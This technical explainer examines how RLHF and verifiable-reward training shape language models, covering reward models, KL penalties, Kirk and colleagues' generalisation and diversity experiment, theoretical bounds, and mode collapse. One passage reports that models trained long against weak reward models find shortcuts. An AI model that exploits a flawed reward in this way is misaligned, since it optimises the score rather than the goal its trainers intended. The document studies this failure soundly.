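# Why language models struggle to carry learned strategies into open-ended tasks without an explicit reward

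## How language models learn from reward, and what it means for a task to lack one

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. To produce an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the network to predict text, then train it further to make it useful. A growing share of this further training uses reward. A program or a second model scores each answer, and an algorithm changes the network's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This works very well when the score is easy to compute. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for correct answers in mathematics, code and logic. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6%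 to 77.9%.

An *explicit reward* is a numerical score, from a stated rule or a trained scorer, that a model is trained to increase. This training produces *learned strategies*, which are ways of approaching problems that the model has become more likely to use, such as working step by step. Many of the requests people make of language models are *open-ended tasks*, which either have no single correct result and no fixed scoring rule, or have a goal the model must infer or choose. Whether learned strategies help with these tasks depends a good deal on how training produced them.

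### The training stages

The stages are easiest to see on a single prompt: "What is the capital of France?"

Language models are first trained to predict text. The network processes a huge body of text, and training adjusts its weights to make each actual next token more probable. The result is a *base model*. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which a base model, asked for the capital of France, may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" and then ask about Italy. This is a good prediction of what comes next in a list of questions, but it is useless to the person asking. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch. It adds that developers often cannot fix the mismatch by training on the user's real objective, such as getting a funny reply, because nobody can write that objective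 down.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) avoids the problem through imitation. People or other models write example answers, and the network learns to predict them token by token. The model now answers our prompt with "The capital of France is Paris." The method needs examples of good answers but no definition of one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage to train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

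Next comes the *reward model*, a separate network that puts a score on any answer. Its raw material is human comparison. Labellers might see the one-line answer about Paris beside another that wanders through three paragraphs of city history, and mark the short one as better. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine answers at a time, over 33,000 prompts. They trained the reward model so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a labeller will prefer:

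$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If a reward model scores response A one point higher than response B, it predicts a 73% chance that a labeller prefers A. A two-point gap raises that to 88%. A score of 3 means nothing without another score to compare it with. The scores are also less precise than their decimals suggest. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some labellers' choices predicted the others' choices about 70% of the time.

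*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the language model, which researchers call the *policy* at this stage. The policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of the answers that scored well. The policy still answers our prompt with "Paris", but training changes the answer's length, its tone, and whether it includes a helpful sentence about the Seine.

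*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a *verifier*, a program or small model that compares an answer with a reference answer or runs tests on it. For the France prompt, the reference is "Paris", and any reply whose final answer matches earns the full reward, whatever its tone. Lambert and colleagues (2024) coined the name in *Tulu 3*. They trained on roughly 30,000 prompts, made up of school and competition mathematics and instructions with constraints that a program can test. Guo and colleagues had their model put mathematical answers in a fixed format, such as a box, and ran its code against test cases.

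In practice, developers skip, repeat and combine these stages. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model behind the AIME figures above, skipped SFT and trained the base model directly on verifiable rewards. The released DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT twice and reinforcement learning twice, and the last round used both verifiers and reward models. Lambert describes 2026 recipes in which developers train several specialist models separately and then distil them into one. These variations make the evidence harder to interpret. If a released model writes dull stories, its developers may not know which stage is responsible, and outsiders are even less likely to know.

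### The two objectives

RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer that the policy wrote, $r$ the reward model's score and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model that training started from. The second term is the *KL penalty*. It measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and beta sets the price of moving. Suppose training has made some answer ten times as probable as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so with beta at 0.1 that answer loses 0.23 points of its score. The penalty exists because the reward model is only an estimate. A policy that strays far from its starting point can find answers that score well and read badly.

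RLVR keeps the same form and replaces $r(x,y)$ with

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Tulu 3* gave 10 points for a correct answer and kept the penalty. Guo and colleagues set the penalty's weight, beta, to 0.001 for R1-Zero, which is close to zero. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward under the same training recipe and set beta to zero throughout.

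The algorithm that trained R1-Zero used rewards only to compare answers to the same question. It sampled 16 answers to each question, subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divided by the standard deviation. Suppose the only reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an adjusted reward of about +1.7 and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question. The same would be true of a task where good and bad work receive the same score.

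Verifiers also make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats them as noisy, meaning that they reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. *Tulu 3* reports an example from testing models on competition mathematics. Its developers had previously looked for the final answer in only one way, and looking in three ways sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points, because the models had written the right answer in the wrong format.

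### What remains once training ends

Reward changes a model's weights during training. Developers then freeze the weights and release the model, and normally nobody scores its replies to users. A coding assistant may run tests as it works and read the results, but those results are added to the prompt as text and do not change the weights.

Language models receive no explicit reward in nearly all ordinary use, even when they answer maths questions. But those questions closely resemble the ones models were rewarded for answering in training, and success still means the same thing. On an open-ended task, success means something the training did not score, so the question is which trained behaviours still help.

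Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero by rewarding only correct final answers and a tidy format, not the reasoning itself. Over training, the model's reasoning still grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own steps, reconsidered, and tried other approaches. These strategies increased the reward because they led to more correct answers. Checking a line of algebra works because there is an equation to check it against. A model can also check and revise a paragraph of condolence, but nothing in the training determines whether the changes improve it.

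RLHF has a milder version of the same gap. Chaudhari and colleagues note that the people who judge a finished model may differ from the people whose preferences trained the reward model, so the training reward may not match the standard used to judge the model later.

### Four ways a task can lack a reward

No rule can check whether a eulogy is good. A program can check that it has fewer than 300 words, but not that it sounds like the woman who died. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that dependable reward models are hard to build for writing, and that a language model trained for long against a weak one finds shortcuts. They therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of their final training round. Tasks without a checkable answer are common. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customer prompts in the InstructGPT data, against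 about 18% for classification and question answering. Developers can still produce a score for such tasks by using a reward model, a written list of criteria or another language model as judge, but that score is a substitute for a judgement that no rule can make.

"Improve this system" has a different defect because the user hasn't said which improvement they want or what they would refuse to give up for it. Faster, cheaper, safer and easier to maintain are all improvements, and a program could measure several of them. The model needs to work out what the person wants, or ask. The InstructGPT labellers were told to infer the user's intent and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Skipping them was a sensible way to keep the data clean, but it meant the vaguest requests got no example answers or rankings.

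A task can also have a goal that is hidden from the model. In a game without instructions, for example, the code determines exactly when the player has won, so success is easy to check, but the model isn't told what counts as winning. It has to guess the rules by trying actions and watching what changes, and good judgment about writing doesn't help with that. An action that gets no reward may still be the most informative one available.

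Finally, the model may have to choose its own goal. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an *agent*, a model that acts over many steps with tools, and had it propose its own tasks. It solved the tasks well but chose them poorly. The paper defines open-ended environments as those with "no fixed end state, task horizon, or terminal objective", meaning that no state counts as finished, the work has no set length, and no final goal ranks above the others. Writing a eulogy is not open-ended by that definition, since the work ends when the speech is written. An open-ended task in the wider sense can be short and have an obvious purpose, so results from agents left to run indefinitely may not apply to it.

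Nachkov and colleagues also argue that "there is no absolute open-endedness". Every agent chooses within limits set by its architecture, environment and instructions, even when the instruction is as loose as a request to maximise long-term creative impact. In an experiment, a prompt that tells an agent to be curious therefore already supplies part of the goal.

### Three meanings of "struggle"

The claim that models struggle with open-ended tasks can mean that they do worse on those tasks than they do on tasks with a reward, than people do, or than the same models did before reward training. People often switch between these meanings, but each needs its own evidence.

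R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME and 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge model compares a system's replies to everyday requests with those of a reference model. The difference between these scores is meaningless because the first is an accuracy and the second is a win rate. A comparison with another model trained from the same base is more informative. The finished DeepSeek-R1, whose training also covered general requests, scored 79.8% on AIME, barely more than R1-Zero, and 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2. This is decent evidence that rewards for correct answers alone left conversational ability undeveloped. The size of the gap warrants some caution, because the preference data for DeepSeek-R1 came from another language model's judgments of pairs of answers, which is close to what AlpacaEval measures.

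Comparing a model with people requires human results on the same task. AIME has these from its human competitors, whose average score R1-Zero passed. AlpacaEval doesn't, because a win rate against another model doesn't show how a competent person would have done. For a eulogy or an unexplained game, researchers have to recruit participants, give them the same material and time as the model, and have judges assess the results without knowing who produced them. The choice of participants also affects the comparison, since a professional speechwriter and a grieving nephew would set quite different standards for a eulogy.

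To show that reward training made a model worse, researchers need to test the earlier model on the same tasks under the same conditions. Ouyang and colleagues found that their RLHF models did worse than GPT-3, the base model, on several public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation. Mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training reversed much of the decline. On requests from customers, however, labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, so some of the apparent gain came from comparing InstructGPT with a base model whose prompt did not show what sort of text to produce.

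The same model can also succeed under one of the three meanings and fail under another. Yin and colleagues trained a small base model on competition mathematics with a verifier, and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. The same base model reached 61.2% when trained on conversation with a reward model. The maths-trained model therefore improved greatly on its starting point but remained far behind the model trained on conversation. Neither win rate measures how people would judge the replies. The test also takes only one answer per prompt, so it would not show whether a model had begun to give nearly the same reply every time.

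## What RLHF did to generalisation and diversity in a controlled experiment

RLHF can change both how good a model's answers are and how much they differ from one another. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They compared versions of the same base model before and after RLHF, on inputs like the training ones and on unfamiliar inputs. They ran the experiment in 2023 on models that are small by today's standards, so the numbers are out of date, but the design is still useful because it isolates the effect of RLHF.

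### The models and the tests

The base model was Meta's LLaMA 7B, which has 7 billion parameters. One task was summarising Reddit posts. Kirk and colleagues trained an SFT model on about 120,000 posts with summaries, and a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries. They then trained the SFT model further with RLHF, setting the KL penalty's weight, beta, to 0.05.

Kirk and colleagues also tested *best-of-N sampling*, which uses a reward model without any reinforcement learning. The SFT model writes N answers to a prompt (16 in this experiment), the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so it can only return answers the SFT model could already write. It also takes more compute, since every reply requires generating and scoring 16 answers. Best-of-16 served as a control because it and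 RLHF both use the reward model, so the reward model alone can't explain a difference in their behavior.

For the other task, following instructions, Kirk and colleagues used SFT, reward and RLHF models that another team had built from LLaMA 7B for a research project called AlpacaFarm. The SFT model was trained on examples from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model.

Each task had a test set that resembled the training data and at least one *out-of-distribution* (OOD) set, whose inputs came from a different source or were of a different kind. The summarisation models were trained on Reddit posts and also tested on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The instruction-following models were tested on AlpacaEval, a collection of requests from several public datasets, and on a harder set called Sequential Instructions. A typical request in the harder set is to summarise the history of the Cold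 War, explain its outcome and discuss its significance today. The model answers all the steps in a single reply.

GPT-4 read each input, the model's answer and a reference answer, then picked the better answer. A model's score is the percentage of these comparisons it won.

### Generalisation

The *generalisation gap* is the score on familiar inputs minus the score on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. A small gap is desirable only if the scores are also high. For example, a model that wins 50% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 35% on news has a gap of 15 points, while a model that wins 20% and 15% has a gap of 5 points but is worse at both.

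On summarisation, best-of-16 performed best, followed by RLHF and then SFT, on both Reddit posts and news. All three did worse on news by similar amounts, so RLHF generalised no better than SFT to the new material.

The reward model worked well on the news articles. It picked the summary that people preferred 75.8% of the time on Reddit posts and 71.6% of the time on news. People agree with each other less about news summaries (about 66% of the time, against about 70% for Reddit), so Kirk and colleagues think the reward model may have lost no real accuracy. The best-of-16 results fit this explanation. If the SFT model and the reward model had both got worse on news, best-of-16 should have dropped further than SFT did, but both dropped by the same amount.

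GPT-4, the judge, matched the human preference labels about as often as people match each other, but a smaller check raises some doubt about its ratings. Two people and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the references on 25 inputs from each dataset. On news, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference in six of 25 cases and the SFT summary in two, while the people gave both models a win rate of 30%. The sample is far too small to overturn the main result, but it provides the only human ratings of the LLaMA summarisers.

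On instruction following, RLHF beat both SFT and best-of-16 on all three test sets. The generalisation gaps on AlpacaEval were about equal. RLHF had a clearly smaller gap than SFT only on Sequential Instructions, the hardest shift. Answer length may explain part of this, since RLHF models tend to write longer replies, which gives them more room to cover every part of a multi-step request.

GPT-4 also compared the SFT and RLHF answers directly. RLHF's win rate rose by about 3.5 points from the familiar instructions to AlpacaEval, which Kirk and colleagues first read as a sign of better generalisation. In their conclusion, they more cautiously describe RLHF as generalising "similarly or slightly worse than SFT" on the easier shifts. The safest conclusion is that the easier shifts don't show which method generalises better.

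They repeated the summarisation work with OPT, an older family of Meta models, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They split the Reddit data by post length, sentiment or forum, for example training a model on posts under 245 words and testing it on longer ones. At the largest size, best-of-N again scored highest, followed by RLHF and then SFT. However, a separate reward model scored the summaries, which may favour methods that work by raising a reward model's score.

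Best-of-N did little for the smallest OPT models. Reward models with 125 and 350 million parameters picked the preferred summary about half the time, which is no better than chance, so they couldn't reliably select the best of many answers.

The RLHF models beat the SFT models in absolute terms on every OOD set, so these results do not show that RLHF harms generalisation. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), however, write in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* that RLHF policies are prone to failure on OOD inputs and long tasks, and they cite "Kirk et al., 2023" among other sources. Their reference list shows that the citation is to a paper on reward models by Matthew Kirk, not to this experiment, whose lead author is Robert Kirk.

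### Diversity

To measure *output diversity*, Kirk and colleagues took 500 inputs and sampled 16 outputs for each. Call the set of outputs for input $i$ $O^i$, and let $D$ be any measure of how varied a set of texts is. *Per-input diversity* is the average variety among answers to the same input:

$$\text{PerInput}_D = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500} D(O^i)$$

*Across-input diversity* takes only the first answer to each input and measures the variety of that collection:

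$$\text{AcrossInput}_D = D\big(\{O^1[1],\, O^2[1],\, \dots,\, O^{500}[1]\}\big)$$

Suppose a model summarises two posts four times each, and $D$ is the number of different summaries divided by the total. For a post about a landlord, the model writes "Landlord kept my deposit" three times and "Deposit dispute with landlord" once, so $D$ is 2/4, or 0.5. For a post about a dog, it writes "My dog ate the wedding cake" all four times, so $D$ is 1/4, or 0.25. Per-input diversity is the average of these two values, 0.375. Across-input diversity compares the first summary of each post. These are different, so it is 2/2, or 1. The model repeats itself on each post but summarises the two posts differently. If the first summary of both posts had been "I need advice", across-input diversity would have been 0.5. The tendency to concentrate on a few similar answers is called *mode collapse*.

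The real experiment used three measures of variety:

- Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) counts the different runs of one to five words, with a correction for length. It measures variety of wording.
- The Sentence-BERT measure uses a small network to turn each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates how far apart those lists are.
- The NLI (natural language inference) measure uses a model that detects whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Contradictions raise the score and implications lower it.

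"My landlord kept my deposit" and "The owner won't return my money" share almost no words but mean nearly the same thing, so they score as different on EAD and similar on Sentence-BERT. "My landlord returned my deposit" contradicts both, which raises the NLI diversity score. More diversity of this kind is hardly an improvement in a summariser, because contradictory summaries of the same post can't all be right.

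For the LLaMA summarisers, RLHF sharply cut per-input diversity on EAD and Sentence-BERT but made no meaningful difference on NLI. Across-input diversity fell only slightly. Best-of-16 matched or exceeded SFT on across-input diversity of wording and meaning, so the fall must come from how RLHF used the reward model's score to change the weights, rather than from using a reward model to pick answers.

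The OPT results come with exact figures. These are for the largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters:

| Measure | Per-input, SFT | Per-input, RLHF | Across-input, SFT | Across-input, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording (EAD) | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning (Sentence-BERT) | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logic (NLI) | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

After RLHF, the LLaMA model wrote nearly the same summary every time it saw the same post. Across different posts, its summaries were almost as varied as the SFT model's. Kirk and colleagues present this small drop as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF makes a model's answers to different inputs more alike. The smaller OPT models mostly show the same drop, but the largest one doesn't. There is much stronger evidence that RLHF makes a model repeat itself on a single input.

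All of these diversity results come from summarisation. Kirk and colleagues also ran initial diversity tests on the instruction-following models and found no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF. They suspect this is because the measures suit short outputs, such as a single sentence, while instruction-following replies are longer, and longest after RLHF. Even if they are right, the loss of diversity remains unconfirmed on instruction following, the more open-ended of the two tasks.

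### Raising the KL penalty

A heavier KL penalty should preserve more diversity, though with somewhat lower reward, because it keeps the policy closer to the SFT model, whose answers are varied. This is consistent with the theory in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), under which a small beta (the weight on the penalty) should make a model's preferences among answers more extreme.

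Kirk and colleagues tried the penalty coefficient beta at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0 on the LLaMA summariser. Higher values generally made the summaries worse, as expected, but they also made them less diverse, which the paper does not explain. Training with a heavy penalty may never have got close to the policy that the theory describes. A developer could not restore diversity in this set-up by raising the penalty.

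Kirk and colleagues suspect that some trade-off between performance and diversity is unavoidable, but that the methods of the time made it worse than necessary. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) later gave some support to the second claim, reporting both more diverse answers and higher GPT-4 scores than ordinary RLHF on an out-of-distribution test.

### What theory guarantees about new prompts

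The experiment measured generalisation without explaining it. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, offer a mathematical guarantee. Let $J$ be the RLHF objective, which is average reward minus the KL penalty, over all prompts the model might receive. They bound how far a policy trained on $n$ prompts falls short of the best possible policy:

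$$J(\pi_{\text{best}}) - J(\pi_{\text{trained}}) \;\le\; \tilde{O}\big(n^{-1/2}\big)$$

The symbol on the right means "at most a constant times $n^{-1/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors", so quadrupling the number of prompts halves the bound.

The proof assumes that the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of a fixed list of numbers, called features, that describe each answer. If warmth has a weight of 2 and length a weight of −0.5, an answer with warmth 3 and length 4 earns 6 − 2 = 4. Real preferences often aren't linear. For example, one joke may improve a eulogy but a fifth may ruin it, which a single weight on humour can't represent. Li and colleagues warn that their bounds may not capture the risks when preferences are complex and non-linear.

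The central condition is *feature coverage*. A feature's weight can be learned only if the possible answers to some training prompt differ in that feature. If every answer to the training prompts is equally humourless, the rewards contain no information about how much humour is worth, which becomes a problem when someone requests a wedding speech. Li and colleagues split the features of any answer into a part that the training prompts cover and a leftover part. The bound holds if the largest leftover shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$, so that ten times as many prompts leave at most a tenth as much uncovered. Adding prompts achieves this only if they bring new kinds of variation, so more geometry problems would not help a model learn about humour.

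The result is also limited because Li and colleagues assume that new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts and that the true rewards are known, whereas real RLHF has to learn them from comparisons. They checked the bound in simulations, without a language model. In their analysis, stochastic gradient ascent, a basic version of the training that developers use, takes $n^4$ steps to match the $n^{-1/2}$ rate. With 10,000 prompts that is $10^{16}$ steps, so the theorem shows what is possible in principle and doesn't describe any real training run.

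Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, drop the linear assumption and let the reward model make mistakes. In their bound, the damage from those mistakes is at most the reward model's typical error on its own training data multiplied by a coverage factor. The factor grows as the prompts and answers in use move away from the ones in the preference data. Its prompt part is

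$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training}}\left[\left(\frac{\text{probability of the prompt in use}}{\text{probability of the prompt in training}}\right)^2\right]}$$

Suppose that open-ended requests make up 1% of the preference data and half of what users ask, and that the two sources otherwise match. Open-ended requests are then 50 times as common in use as in training, and the factor is about 5. If the reward model's typical error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound on the damage is 0.5 before any change in the policy's answers. If a kind of request never appears in the preference data, the factor is infinite and the bound places no limit on the damage.

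A model can generalise well even where a theoretical bound guarantees nothing. The LLaMA reward model was trained only on Reddit posts, so Tang and colleagues' bound would guarantee nothing about news articles, yet its accuracy on them barely fell. Feature coverage may explain this, since a good news summary is accurate, brief and focused on what matters, and summaries of Reddit posts vary in the same qualities. Generalisation to a game with unexplained rules looks much less likely, because a good move there may be one that reveals a rule, and answers to summarisation prompts don't differ in how much they reveal about a game's rules.

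### Extending the results to open-ended tasks

Kirk and colleagues did not test tasks without a reward model or agents that act over many steps, so applying their results to open-ended tasks requires an inference. RLHF improves a typical answer but makes repeated answers more alike, and some open-ended work, such as naming a shop or working out the rules of a game, depends on trying different things. The inference is that RLHF should help when the user takes the first answer and hurt when success depends on variety.

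Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a prompt well but always repeats itself. Its chance of giving at least one good answer in sixteen attempts is still 50%. Another model has only a 20% chance per attempt, but its attempts are independent, so its chance of at least one good answer in sixteen is $1 - 0.8^{16}$, or about 97%. The second model is better for a user who can recognise a good answer among sixteen, though the first is better for someone who reads only one. Kirk and colleagues similarly suggest that SFT may suit story generation and red-teaming, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave, but they didn't test either.

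There are good reasons to doubt that the inference holds everywhere. A model that finds the main point of a Reddit post should summarise it similarly each time, but a request for a story has many good answers, so the summaries don't show how much RLHF would narrow stories. The instruction-following tests, which were closer to story requests, showed no clear loss of diversity. However, *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that when models were trained by reinforcement learning on checkable questions, their answers became less diverse on unsolved questions as well as solved ones, so narrowing can spread beyond the answers that earned the reward.

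The inference is weakest for agents. Per-input diversity compares answers that the model wrote to the same prompt without seeing the others. An agent's prompt usually contains a record of what it has already tried, so its input changes after every action. A model with very low per-input diversity could use that record to avoid what failed and try something new at each step, or it could ignore the record and keep repeating itself. The summarisation results don't show which is more likely.

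A direct test would be to train SFT and RLHF versions of one base model and give both the same open-ended task and number of attempts. Judges who didn't know which model was which would compare the first attempts, then the best attempt from each set. If the inference is right, the RLHF model should win on first attempts, but its lead should shrink or reverse on the best attempts. For agents, the game used in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) would be a reasonable choice, since players explore by combining elements to discover new ones. That study compared models that differ in size, developer and training, so it can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

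## Why optimising a reward narrows a model's outputs

After RLHF, the model in Kirk and colleagues' experiment wrote nearly identical summaries each time it was given the same post. The mathematics of the RLHF objective partly explains this. For any reward and starting model, a short formula gives the policy that maximises the objective, and that policy is often much less varied than the starting model. Real training runs don't reach this policy exactly, and models also lose diversity in training stages that use no reward, so the formula explains only some of the loss of diversity that researchers have measured.

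### The optimal policy

Take one prompt with a fixed set of possible answers. The objective is the average reward minus beta times the KL penalty, and the policy that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of its reward divided by beta.

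To see why, rearrange the formula to get $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$ and substitute this for the reward in the objective. The $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives this identity. The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every policy. The KL term is zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest at $\pi^*$.

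Suppose someone asks for a bakery name and the model knows only three:

| | The Daily Loaf | Crumb | Second Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Optimum, beta = 1 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Optimum, beta = 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Optimum, beta = 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

"Second Rise" scores only 0.2 higher than the others. With beta at 0.1, that difference multiplies its probability relative to theirs by $e^2$, or about 7. With beta at 0.05, the factor is $e^4$, or about 55.

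The other two names have equal rewards, so "The Daily Loaf" stays 5/3 times as likely as "Crumb" at every value of beta. If all three names had earned the same reward, the optimum would be the starting model. A good answer that the starting model rarely gives therefore stays rare compared with equally good answers that it gives often.

Verifiable rewards work the same way. Suppose a model solves a maths problem by a familiar method 30% of the time, solves it by an unusual method 2% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 68%. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. With beta at 0.1, the optimum has almost no wrong answers, and the two methods rise to about 94% and 6%. Both become about three times as common, so the model still uses the familiar method 15 times as often as the unusual one.

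### Whether the objective is built to collapse

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, with the usual settings, the correct solution to the problem developers set is a policy that concentrates on very few answers. Training would therefore produce such a policy even with unlimited compute, good data and a perfect optimiser, so they conclude that researchers have been wrong to treat lost diversity as a training accident.

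Their first reason is that an answer's probability at the optimum grows exponentially with its reward. With beta at 0.001, the value Guo and colleagues used for R1-Zero, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer about $10^{43}$ times more likely than another answer that was equally likely under the reference model. This is especially worrying when the reward comes from human preferences. In the reward model that Ouyang and colleagues used, a difference of 0.1 means that about 52.5% of labellers would choose the higher-scoring answer, but a model at the optimum with the same beta would almost always produce that answer over the other.

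The second reason is the one the two maths methods illustrate: equally rewarded answers keep their old ratio, whatever the value of beta.

A KL penalty can keep every answer possible while leaving some too unlikely for any user to see. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that if the starting model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum under a KL penalty. It concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, which seems to contradict the claim that optimising a reward narrows a model's outputs. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as collapse, since an answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$ is still technically possible.

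Another possible way to keep variety is to change the type of penalty. RLHF normally uses *reverse KL*, which penalises the policy for writing answers that the starting model would rarely write. *Forward KL* penalises it for dropping answers that the starting model gives often. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum under forward KL has a different formula but can also concentrate on a few answers. For the bakery names, forward KL gives almost the same probabilities as reverse KL when beta is 0.1. At 0.05 it gives 0.12, 0.07 and 0.81, which is less extreme but still narrow. Li (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, is more optimistic and calls changing the type of penalty a powerful tool for making reasoning models more diverse.

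### Raters who prefer familiar text

The formula leaves equally rewarded answers in their old proportions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters don't reward equally good answers equally, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

plus a noise term. Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text. The starting model's probability serves as the measure of typicality. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

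$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If the three bakery names are equally good and alpha and beta are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, and training changes their probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With beta at 0.05, the exponent is 3, and "The Daily Loaf" rises from 0.5 to 0.78. Without the bias, training would not have changed any of the three probabilities.

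To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated alpha at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another.

This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but it doesn't show why. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable, so some of the apparent bias could be a preference for clarity. The estimates also can't be used directly in the exponent, because they come from log-probabilities per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

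### What a finite training run does

With beta at 0.001, the optimum can require probability ratios so extreme that developers stop training long before the model reaches them. They also can't adjust the probability of one answer alone, because all the answers depend on the same weights.

Sampling causes a different problem, because the algorithm learns only from the answers the policy samples. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups of 16. In the other 85%, training rewards the common correct answers, and the rare one can become less probable even though it is just as good, which makes it less likely to appear in the next group. A finite training run can therefore produce a policy that is less extreme than the optimal one in some respects but narrower in others.

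GX-Chen and colleagues saw this narrowing when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for either number in the right format. The optimum would have kept both numbers in their starting proportions. In all but one of the ordinary runs, across several values of beta, the model ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which it already preferred.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards narrow outputs to maximising average reward. On this account, the KL penalty counteracts collapse without removing its cause, so developers have to tune it carefully. This may partly explain why a heavier penalty failed to restore diversity for Kirk and colleagues, although nobody has shown that it does.

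The length of training also matters. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, with eight attempts per problem. They tested it on two sets of difficult problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, accuracy on a single attempt barely changed (37.3% to 37.7%), but the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

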